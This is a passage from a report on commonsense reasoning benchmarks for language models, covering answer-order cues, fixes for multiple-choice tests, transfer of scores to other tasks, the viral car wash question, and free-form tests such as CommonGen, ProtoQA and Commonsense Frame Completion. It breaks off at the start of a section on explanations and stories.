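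Making a model's answers more stable doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer before seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, the share of MMLU answers that changed fell from 20.3% to 12.6%, with no significant change in accuracy. Hanna and Feng also had models score each option separately from 0 to 100, which removes the order. Accuracy rose in three of the eight model-benchmark combinations and fell in five. This method does especially badly on options such as "all of the above", which make no sense without the others.

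Worked examples in the prompt add another cue. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA from 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a right answer chosen at random. A model should score about 25%. The researchers showed 13 models five worked examples before each question, and put the right answer in the same position in the examples and the question. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. In its written reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b cited the examples as grounds for its choice.

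The researchers created that pattern deliberately, and it would be less clear in a benchmark that varies the position of the right answer. The result shows that models can exploit such a pattern, but not that their usual scores come from doing so. Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option. Median scores on NonsenseQA fell by 12.5 to 52 points, though some models still scored around 50%. On CommonsenseQA, the same change made the accuracy of 12 of the 13 models vary less with the position of the right answer. Testers can therefore remove much of the effect of letters and still use multiple choice.

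### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that the format is flawed but worth keeping for some purposes. People who design examinations for students have dealt with similar problems for a century, and the researchers borrow several of their remedies:

- Question writers should follow a published checklist, such as having exactly one right answer and no distractor that is obviously wrong, and release it with the dataset.
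- The same person or program should write the right and wrong options, using the same sources.
- Test builders should keep adding new questions, so that models can't have memorised them, and look for questions that people find easy and models find hard.
- Scoring should discourage guessing. A test can deduct marks for wrong answers and allow a model to decline to answer, ask how confident it is in each option, or have it eliminate options until it is unsure.
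- Builders should use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question together.

Deducting marks for wrong answers only partly corrects for guessing. On a test with m options, a deduction of 1/(m − 1) for each wrong answer makes the expected gain from blind guessing zero. With four options, the deduction is a third of a mark. But a model that can rule out two options gains a third of a mark on average by guessing between the others, whether it ruled them out through knowledge or because they were badly written. The deduction can change how models rank only if some of them leave questions unanswered, because when every model answers every question, the adjusted score rises in step with accuracy.

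Item response theory does more to identify bad questions. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose only one of ten models gets a question right. If it is the strongest model, the question is probably just hard. If it is the weakest, a is likely to be negative, which suggests a faulty key. The share of models that answered correctly is 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The method can't tell what the skill is, however. If most of the questions reward the same shortcut, θ will partly measure how good a model is at using that shortcut.

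Even with these repairs, choosing an answer is still different from producing one, and Balepur and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They recommend multiple choice for reading comprehension and for judging objective facts, but consider it poorly suited to subjective questions, including many about common sense. For other purposes, they propose having the model write a short answer without options, or choose an option and explain why. A model that answered that Ash would feel proud of passing the test could then earn partial credit for a good explanation, even if the answer key had a different answer. A written answer also avoids penalising a model that can produce the right answer but picks the wrong letter for it.

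They also argue that tests should resemble how people use language models. They estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. This is a good reason to test writing if the aim is to predict how useful a model will be, but it doesn't show which format measures common sense better. They still keep multiple choice because judging free-form replies, whether by people or models, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce, and easy for developers to game.

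*BenchMarker*, a later project by a team that includes all three researchers, applied the checklist idea by using language models to check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Questions taken from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or programs. On SocialIQA, ten models averaged 79% on questions that broke two or more rules and 97% on the rest. For CommonsenseQA, the figures were 77% and 89%. These gaps are consistent with bad writing making models look less competent, though the clearer questions may also be easier in other ways. Across all 12 benchmarks, removing the questions that broke two or more rules moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random did.

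Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. By the same automated check, 18% of questions in HellaSwag had more than one right answer, compared with 4% in GoldenSwag, its cleaned version. But grammatical mismatches between question and options affected 79% of questions in GoldenSwag, up from 68% in HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra machine-written distractors, had more distractors that were correct than MMLU did. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change".

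*BenchMarker* also asked three language models to fix questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using a list of each question's faults. The share of questions that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault. The checker itself is imperfect. The best single model agreed with human labels about rule-breaking 82% of the time, while a model that always answered "no fault" would have agreed 74% of the time.

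## Whether scores carry over to other questions and tasks

The critics' fourth premise is that benchmark scores don't carry over to other questions and tasks. A model with common sense should do about as well on reworded questions, on a different commonsense benchmark, and on other tasks that require the same everyday knowledge. The evidence differs across the three.

### The same questions in other words

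*WinoWhat* is a reworded version of WinoGrande's validation set, the 1,267 items that researchers mostly use because the answers to the official test items are secret. Its builders rewrote each sentence to put the blank last. For example, "Priya lent Joan an umbrella because _ had left hers at home" might become "Priya lent Joan an umbrella, and the one who had left hers at home was _". They used five language models to generate rewordings, picked the best one for each sentence, and edited 433 of those by hand. They also removed 82 items they considered faulty.

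All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the reworded sentences, by 6 to 12 points. Six of them are shown here.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% |

These drops are larger than they look, because guessing scores 50%. Llama 2 70B kept about 70% of its above-chance accuracy, and OPT 66B kept about 40%.

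The researchers suspect that models rely on artefacts or memorised items instead of reasoning, but the scoring rule changed along with the wording. For an original sentence, the evaluator puts each name in the blank and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words that follow, here "had left hers at home". Nothing follows the blank in a reworded sentence, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two names themselves. This favours Joan if the model gives "Joan" a higher probability than "Priya" regardless of context, whereas the original rule takes the name as given. The researchers think their rule better measures whether a model has understood the sentence, but they accept that it could explain the drop.

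Differences in scoring can be that large. Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the original sentences in this study, while Google reported 83.7% for it, though possibly on the secret test items. The reworded sentences may also be harder to read. Three annotators reviewed 100 of them, and all three accepted 85, but they checked only the grammar and the position of the blank, not whether people still found the answer obvious.

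Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. The training data of the Pythia models contained none of the validation items, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. The first Llama models had 22 of the items in their training data but did not do significantly better on them. Memorisation may matter more for the original Winograd schemas, which have been online for years. Rewording cut Llama 2 70B's score from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100 schemas, and from 79% to 70% on 100 of WinoGrande's secret test items. Samples of that size have margins of error of up to ten points.

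### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

In 2020, Kejriwal and Shen trained RoBERTa on one commonsense benchmark at a time and tested each version on all five in their study. Of the two benchmarks not yet described in this report, aNLI requires choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, and CycIC consists of five-option questions about everyday facts and simple logic. The figures are dated, but few studies have tested transfer so directly.

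| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 82% | 61% | 70% | 53% | 44% |
| HellaSwag | 68% | 84% | 70% | 52% | 35% |
| PIQA | 68% | 56% | 76% | 51% | 37% |
| SocialIQA | 69% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 51% |
| CycIC | 63% | 49% | 63% | 49% | 81% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Kejriwal and Shen measured how much accuracy RoBERTa lost when it was tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on, as a share of its accuracy when the two were the same. The loss ranged from 7% to 57% and was always smallest on PIQA. This measure makes PIQA look easier to transfer to than it is, because guessing every answer would produce a loss of only 34% on PIQA, compared with 75% on CycIC. After correction for guessing, RoBERTa kept between 25% and 79% of its above-chance accuracy when the benchmark changed, and about half on average.

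Kejriwal and Shen concluded that the trained models were probably picking up biases in each dataset. That is plausible, since other researchers have found biases in HellaSwag and PIQA, but training on a benchmark also teaches a model what kind of answer its questions require. A SocialIQA question might be about why someone did something, while a HellaSwag question is about which line comes next in a caption. A person who had practised on one kind of question would also score lower on the other at first. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of this kind of practice from the effect of relying on biases.

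Questions in aNLI and PIQA have only two options, so models that get the same question wrong must give the same wrong answer. This weakens one of Kejriwal and Shen's smaller findings, that whenever all four versions of the model trained on other benchmarks got a question in these sets wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. The paper took this as a possible sign that models favour some options regardless of the question.

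### Predicting performance on outside tasks

Evaluators now seldom train a model on a benchmark before testing it, so a more useful question is whether the models that rank highest on one test also rank highest on another. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, OPT and Pythia. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

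Each model took 19 tests. Four were WinoGrande, HellaSwag, SocialIQA and PIQA, and four were revised versions of these: WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, a filtered SocialIQA and a paraphrased PIQA. Three were controls that should need little common sense, covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic. The other eight were outside tasks that use unstated everyday knowledge in a richer context, such as working out what a misinformed person believes.

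To compare two tests, Gevers and Daelemans used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and looks only at the order of the models. If no models tie, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. For example, if five models keep their order except that first and second swap, and so do fourth and fifth, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

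The reported averages imply that scores on any two of the four original benchmarks typically have a correlation of about 0.92. The order of models therefore carries over from one commonsense benchmark to another, even though some of these benchmarks leak answers through their options. Much of this correlation may come from the models' general ability.

Agreement with the outside tasks is much weaker. When models are scored by accuracy, the average correlation with the eight tasks is 0.38 for PIQA and between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other three original benchmarks. A model's rank on a benchmark differs from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average, compared with about 7.7 places if the two rankings of the 23 models were unrelated. Choosing a model for one of these tasks by its HellaSwag score would be only a little better than choosing at random.

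The correlations behind the average vary widely by task. Most of the significant positive ones are with the false-belief task, where WinoGrande's correlation is 0.88, and with TRIP, which tests whether a model can follow a series of physical events and their consequences. There are also some with a sarcasm task, but mainly when it is scored by accuracy. For implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it, several correlations are negative when the task is scored by macro-F1, which weights every label equally however often it occurs. Better common sense is unlikely to make a model worse at understanding hints, so the negative correlations may reflect a problem with that task or its scoring.

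### Common sense or general ability

Partial correlation is a way to check whether two tests agree only because stronger models do better on both. For each test, the researcher predicts each model's rank from its size, family and scores on the control tests, subtracts the prediction from the actual rank, and correlates the differences across the two tests. The result shows whether models that do better than predicted on HellaSwag also tend to do better than predicted on TRIP.

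None of these partial correlations remained significant after Gevers and Daelemans corrected for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with 23 models and so many factors to control for, a partial correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach significance even before that correction. Some of the estimates were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

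Their other check was leave-one-family-out prediction:

1. Set aside every model in one family, such as Llama 3.
2. Use the other five families to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on an outside task from its size and its average on the control tests.
3. Fit a second formula that also uses its average on the commonsense benchmarks.
4. Apply both formulas to the family set aside.
5. Repeat for each family, then compare all 23 predictions with the real scores.

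R² measures the accuracy of the predictions. It is 1 if every prediction is perfect, 0 if the formula does no better than predicting the average score for every model, and negative if it does worse. For accuracy on the false-belief task, R² rose from about −0.28 with size and controls alone to 0.48 with the best set of commonsense scores. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45.

| Outside task | Items | Prediction better than the average score? |
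|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | about 192 | Yes, by accuracy and macro-F1 |
| Physical plausibility (TRIP) | about 100 | Yes, by accuracy and macro-F1 |
| Presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) | about 201 | Yes, but less so |
| Implicature | about 121 | By macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | about 64 | By macro-F1 only |
| Events and times in dialogue (TimeDial) | 60 | Yes, by accuracy, the only measure used |
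| Sarcasm (SARC7) | about 100 | No |
| Speakers' emotions (CEI) | 31 | No |

The results of the two checks are compatible because partial correlation subtracts all differences between families, while prediction for an unseen family can't. Commonsense scores can therefore improve the predictions just by revealing what kind of family it is. The OPT and Pythia models date from 2022 and 2023 and weren't trained to follow instructions, while all the others date from 2024 and were. A benchmark that separates these groups would improve the predictions without measuring common sense in particular.

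A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to which tasks it predicts. Over the whole set, benchmarks correlated less closely with tasks in their own area (social tasks for SocialIQA, physical and event-based tasks for PIQA and HellaSwag) than with tasks in other areas.

### What repairing a benchmark changed

Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable improvement in prediction from repairing any of the four benchmarks, though there should have been one if artefacts and bad items were why the originals predicted poorly. GoldenSwag, the filtered SocialIQA and the paraphrased PIQA ranked the models in much the same order as the originals. *WinoWhat* changed the order, but its correlation with the false-belief task was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

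This result weakens the argument that *WinoWhat*'s lower scores are more accurate, because a purer measure of common sense should have predicted at least some of the outside tasks better. The other three revisions are further evidence that flawed items can distort scores without changing the ranking much.

### How far the study goes

Some of the outside tests are too small to rank models reliably. On the 31 items about speakers' emotions, a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Much of the ranking on these items is therefore chance, which no benchmark can predict. But small size isn't the whole explanation, because presupposition has the most items of the eight and its correlations with the benchmarks are still not significantly positive.

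The newest models in the study are from 2024, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

The most important limit for the critics' argument is that Gevers and Daelemans scored both the benchmarks and the outside tasks by the log-likelihood of fixed options. Their study therefore doesn't show whether QA scores predict what a model writes or how it behaves in conversation. A shared format should, if anything, make the tests agree more, and Gevers and Daelemans suggest that false beliefs and TRIP transferred best partly because they most resemble the benchmarks. The poor prediction on the other tasks must have a cause other than a difference in format, such as noise, different skills or different wording, and replacing multiple choice would not necessarily remove it.

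### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first attempt, 42 chose "walk". Over ten attempts each, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did. A model could give the right answer without understanding the problem. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on its first attempt on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, then chose "walk" in all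 ten later attempts.

People also found the question harder than its fame suggests. Of 10,000 people who saw the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but the human figure is the share of people who were right on a single attempt. Most people might be right every time, whereas GPT-5 was inconsistent across repeated attempts.

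One question is also a very small test, and this one became famous because models failed it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first gave seven open-weight models the car wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on distance. If a model treats the presence of the car as a requirement, distance should not affect its answer about the car wash.

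Distance strongly affected the answers of all seven models. Qwen3-32B began to favour driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. Needing the car made driving somewhat more likely but did not determine the answer. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference for driving still grew with distance, as it did for coffee. It therefore seems to have been right mainly because its preference for walking is weak. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which may have made the task harder.

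### Removing the reason to drive

A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car has to be there, or because it tends to pick driving regardless. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a test of 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option, and in the other a small edit removes the requirement. For example, carrying a couch home on foot becomes carrying a lamp. Like scoring Winograd twins together, using these pairs gives no credit for a fixed preference. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better choice in each version.

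The main measure is selectivity, the rate at which a model picks the cautious option when the requirement applies minus the rate at which it does so when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always picks the cautious option is right every time the requirement applies but has a selectivity of 0.

| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
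| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested made the second kind of error more often than the first, so a test with only car-wash-style questions would have overstated their performance. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when Li and colleagues counted only the scenarios with a requirement, but fourth when they counted both versions. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

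The car wash type of requirement, where something has to be at the destination, was still the hardest. On those 16 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always made the right choice when the requirement applied, but GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. On the other types, the average across all ten models was between 92% and 100%, so the strong 2026 models that still fail do so mainly on this one type.

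### Knowledge that a model doesn't apply

Some models seem to have the relevant knowledge but not use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times per condition. Given only the question, the model never gave the right answer, which is to drive. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result first, it was right 85% of the time. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with those instructions alone, but in at most 30% of trials when they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products.

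In both studies the right answer was always to drive, so a prompt that merely made the model more cautious would have appeared to fix the problem. Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations significantly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first hardly changed its answers when a requirement applied, but made it choose the cautious option more often when none did.

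Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, had 12 models write free-form answers to 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that could prompt a model to start calculating. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not go ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. These scores are a poor measure of everyday reliability, because the researchers kept requests that had made a strong model fail.

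The researchers argue that the models have the knowledge but that the wording of the request suppresses it. For four of the models, they took the cases where the model had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked about the impossible step separately from the original request. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the models had the knowledge when they never mentioned the problem, as in 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers.

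A direct commonsense benchmark question about what a slotted spoon can hold would miss this failure. The model would probably answer correctly, but its score would still be a poor guide to whether it accounts for the holes when helping someone with a plan.

### Newer models and the question of format

The original question has lost some of its value as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says it no longer works because models have learned it. But in an informal vote on Opper's website, GPT-5.5 answered "walk", while Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered "drive". GPT-5.5 was also the only one of four models to answer "walk" in another Opper vote. These are single runs, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

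The car wash question is evidence against blaming the failings of benchmarks mainly on their format. It is a choice between two words, the simplest form of multiple choice, yet it exposed a weakness that years of high benchmark scores had not made obvious. Wu and colleagues found similar failures in free-form answers. In both cases, the failures came to light because the obvious cue pointed to the wrong answer, and test builders can write such questions with or without answer options.

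## Tests that ask the model to write the answer

Removing the answer options eliminates odd or ungrammatical distractors, but it also lets a model reply with anything. Free-form tests therefore compare the model's answers with answers that people wrote. CommonGen compares single sentences, and ProtoQA compares a model's ranked list with survey answers from 100 people. Commonsense Frame Completion compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers.

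### A sentence from a handful of words

A CommonGen item is a set of three to five everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". The model has to write one sentence that uses them all and describes an ordinary scene. It can change the form of a word and add people or places. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) designed the task to require two abilities. The model must know how the things relate, such as that people, not dogs, throw frisbees, and must combine familiar words it has not seen together.

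The word sets come from captions of photographs and videos, because words that share a caption usually belong to a real scene. The training data has 32,651 sets, with the captions as example sentences. For the 1,497 sets in the test data, crowd workers wrote new sentences, about five per set. No two words grouped together in the test data are grouped together in the training data, so a model can't easily succeed by reusing a training sentence.

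Lin and colleagues scored the sentences automatically in several ways:

- Coverage is the average share of the given words that appear in the model's sentence.
- BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR mainly reward words and short runs of words that also occur in people's sentences.
- SPICE, which comes from research on image captions, breaks each sentence into objects and relations and measures how well these match.

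For the words "cow", "horse", "lasso" and "ride", one crowd worker wrote, "The cowboy will lasso the cow while riding on the horse." The language model UniLM-v2 generated, "A horse rides a cow with a lasso on it." Both sentences have full coverage because each uses all four words in some form.

Word overlap can miss this kind of absurdity too. If the cow and the cowboy swap places in the worker's sentence, so that the cow does the lassoing, the new sentence has the same words and keeps eight of the ten pairs of adjacent words. The sensible sentence "Two ranchers ride horses and use a lasso on a runaway cow" shares none of those pairs. SPICE should detect the swap, because it records who does what, but it also gives a low score to a sensible scene that no crowd worker described.

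The original results show how widely coverage and good sense can differ. Five graduate students compared sentences from six models on 100 word sets, and four of those models appear here.

| Source of sentences | Coverage | SPICE | Ranked first by the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstLeven | 94.5% | 20.1 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 79.1% | 23.6 | 21.5% |
| BART | 97.4% | 28.0 | 26.3% |
| T5-Large | 95.3% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
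| Crowd workers | 99.3% | 52.4 | not compared |

ConstLeven, a small model with a mechanism for including required words, used nearly as many of them as T5-Large did, but the students hardly ever preferred its sentences. Ranking the six models by SPICE scores gave almost the same order as the students' judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for one version of BLEU.

A SPICE score measures how closely a system's sentences match human-written ones, not what percentage of them make sense. Lin and colleagues got the human figure by scoring each worker's sentence against other workers' sentences for the same words, so even competent writers reach only about 52. USC INK Lab, the group behind the test, ranked systems by SPICE on its *CommonGen Leaderboard* for several years. Dawson reported that the best model had an "accuracy rate" of 31.6%, against 63.5% for people, but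 the 31.6 is T5-Large's SPICE score on an earlier set of human sentences, as an older USC INK Lab leaderboard shows.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether skill at CommonGen helps with other tasks. They had CommonGen-trained models write a sentence for each answer option in CommonsenseQA, and gave these sentences to RoBERTa along with the questions. Sentences from the most helpful model raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.4%, but sentences from two of the other models lowered it. These results are weak evidence that CommonGen measures an ability that other tasks need.

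### Later CommonGen results

By June 2022, the best SPICE score on the leaderboard was 34.6, still far below 52.4. The lab then replaced SPICE with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compares a model's sentence with a human one and picks the better one or declares a tie. The new version uses 400 word sets from Ai2's *CommonGen-Lite*. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 won or tied 50.4% of these comparisons, so the human sentence won just under half.

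The two leaderboards cover different models, and some of the change is real progress. The scoring rule also matters, because a judge can accept a sensible scene that differs from the human-written one, while SPICE gives it a lower score. A judge may also favour sentences written by a closely related model.

The newest results found come from *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026), which tested 11 small open models with GPT-4o as the judge. Without further training, Qwen 2.5 14B won or tied 45.2% of comparisons with human sentences. After training on CommonGen's own example sentences, that fell to 38.5%. Of the six models in the main results, three got worse after this training, two improved and one stayed the same. The researchers point to near-duplicates and incomplete sentences in the training data.

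A larger model wrote new training sentences, which were then filtered for plausibility and variety. All six models did better after training on these sentences, and Gemma 3 27B reached 53.6%. These models are much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, so their scores don't show how hard CommonGen still is.

### A survey as the answer key

ProtoQA uses the format of *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) collected 9,762 of the show's questions from fan websites, mostly for training. For testing, they altered old questions enough to change the answers, and put each new question to 100 crowd workers in the United States. They kept 154 of the new questions, 102 of them for the final test.

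One question was what people usually do before they leave for work. Of the 100 answers, 43 were about washing and 30 about breakfast. The rest fell into small groups, such as locking the door, saying goodbye and praying.

Two experts separately sorted these answers into clusters with the same basic meaning, then agreed on a final version to use as the answer key. "Have a shower" and "wash" would go into one cluster. Each cluster is worth as many points as it has answers. Boratko and colleagues dropped any question whose eight largest clusters held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so the test leaves out questions on which people's answers vary widely.

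The model supplies a ranked list, and a program matches each answer to a cluster. Each cluster earns points only once, so five ways of saying "shower" are worth no more than one. There are two main scores:

- Max Answers@k counts only the first k answers on the list.
- Max Incorrect@k continues down the list until k answers have failed to match a cluster.

Both give the points earned as a percentage of what a perfect list would earn under the same limit. To get the human score, Boratko and colleagues asked 30 more people each question and ranked their answers by frequency. *KEPR* (2023) reports later results on the same test questions, including results for its own system, which combines a language model with dictionary definitions and a program that ranks the answers. All the figures below are historical.

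| | Max Answers@1 | Max Incorrect@3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no extra training | 6.2% | 17.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on ProtoQA | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| GPT-3, with a few worked examples | 47.1% | 47.6% |
| Best *KEPR* system | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| People | 78.4% | 74.0% |

These scores depend heavily on the matching program. The recommended version uses a dictionary of synonyms and almost never gives false credit, but it finds only 58% of the matches that human annotators would make. A looser version, based on RoBERTa, finds 66% but makes many more mistakes.

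Boratko and colleagues also tested a weak system that extracted answers from Reddit posts. When asked what people often replace around the house, its answers included "tune" and "song". Switching from the stricter matcher to the looser one raised the system's Max Answers@1 score from 3.4% to 49.1%, while the human score rose by less than three points.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Nelson Jo, October 2026) used ProtoQA's questions with a different score, total variation distance, which compares the share of people who gave each answer with the share of model outputs that did. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no answer appears in both. Training Llama 3.2 1B on a tenth of the questions reduced its average distance on unseen questions from about 0.74 to 0.67. Even after training,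 none of its answers matched a human one on about 20% of those questions. Llama 3.2 1B is a tiny model from 2024, so the result illustrates the method better than it shows what current models can do.

### Matching the spread of people's answers

In *Every Answer Matters*, Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024) based a new test, Commonsense Frame Completion, on the spread of answers. They argue that common sense mostly concerns what people leave unsaid. For example, anyone told to put water on the burner assumes it goes in a pot or kettle. They also argue that such assumptions are a matter of probability. People usually boil water for cooking or tea, but where clean water is scarce they may well be doing it to kill germs.

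Each item combines a short sentence from CommonGen's data with a detail the sentence leaves out, which may be the person, purpose, tool, time or place. For "putting cheese on the pizza", the missing detail might be the tool, and possible answers include hands and a spoon. A program that maps events and their participants identified the missing details. Cheng and colleagues then collected 100 answers from workers in the United States for each of 101 items, and set aside 46 items for the final test.

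Scoring works as follows:

1. Sort people's answers into clusters. Experts can do this, or a program can represent each answer as a list of numbers and group those that are close together.
2. Sample many answers from the model and match each one to a cluster. If an answer fits several clusters, divide its weight equally among them.
3. Add one to every cluster's count, so that none is zero, and convert the counts to shares.
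4. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The formula is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) ÷ Q(c))

where P(c) is the share of people's answers in cluster c, Q(c) is the model's share, and the sum runs over all clusters. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. It is large if the model rarely or never gives an answer that many people give.

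On the test items, where lower scores are better, the pooled answers of 30 more people scored 0.06. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 0.66, GPT-3.5 0.67 and Llama 2 0.82. A version of GPT-2 trained on ProtoQA scored 0.61, slightly better than GPT-4. GPT-2 is a much weaker model from 2019, so it probably did better because practice on survey questions taught it to vary its answers as a crowd does, not because it knew more about everyday life.

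Some later work has changed the task from writing answers to rating them. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) measured how well a predicted ranking of answers by plausibility agreed with people's ranking. It used the 55 public development items because the test items are not public.

### One question under both scoring rules

Suppose the question is why Omar is filling a bucket with soapy water. The invented counts below show answers from 100 people, 100 answers from each of three models, and the resulting scores.

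| | Wash the car | Mop the floor | Clean the windows | Bathe the dog | Max Answers@1 | Max Answers@3 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | | | |
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 53% | 1.22 |
| Model B | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Model C | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

All three models list washing the car first, so they all get full marks on Max Answers@1. With three answers allowed, a perfect list scores 50 + 30 + 15 = 95 points. Model A gives only one answer and scores 50, or 53% of the maximum.

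Adding one to each count before computing the divergence gives 51, 31, 16 and 6 for people and 101, 1, 1 and 1 for Model A, all out of 104. The four terms are −0.335, 1.024, 0.427 and 0.103, which add up to about 1.22. Most of the divergence comes from the floor, which 30 people mentioned and Model A never did. Model C has the right order but spreads its answers too evenly, which raises its divergence but doesn't affect its ProtoQA scores.

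Model A's bad divergence score may not reflect a failure of common sense. A person who sensibly answered "to wash the car" every time would also score 1.22. The human score of 0.06 comes from a crowd, and no one in it had to reproduce the whole crowd's range of answers. Matching a crowd is a fair goal for a model meant to predict survey results. A household assistant may only need to name the most likely reason and think of others if the first is wrong. Asking the model for a list of reasons would test that ability, but sampling the same question 100 times doesn't.

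The choice of clusters affects the score as much as the formula does. If the experts had put the car, floor and windows into one cluster called "cleaning", people's counts would be 95 and 5, and Model A's divergence would fall from 1.22 to about 0.06 without any change in its answers. Sensible answers can also be marked wrong because nobody in the survey gave them. "To make giant bubbles" is a good reason to fill a bucket with soapy water, but Max Incorrect would count it as an error. Collecting 100 answers makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out.

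Cheng and colleagues tested how well each scoring method detects particular faults by altering sets of answers in known ways and comparing the automatic scores with a reference score. When experts supplied the clusters, the correlations were as follows.

| Fault in the answers | ProtoQA's score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers missing | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Answers in the wrong order | 0.32 | 0.79 |
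| Right order, wrong proportions | −0.03 | 0.25 |

This comparison favours the divergence because the reference score was also a divergence, calculated after experts had done the clustering and matching. It shows that a program can roughly reproduce the experts' sorting, but not that the divergence is a better measure of common sense. Even by this standard, the automatic version was poor at detecting wrong proportions, and detecting them is the reason to prefer a divergence to a ranked list.

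### Explanations and stories

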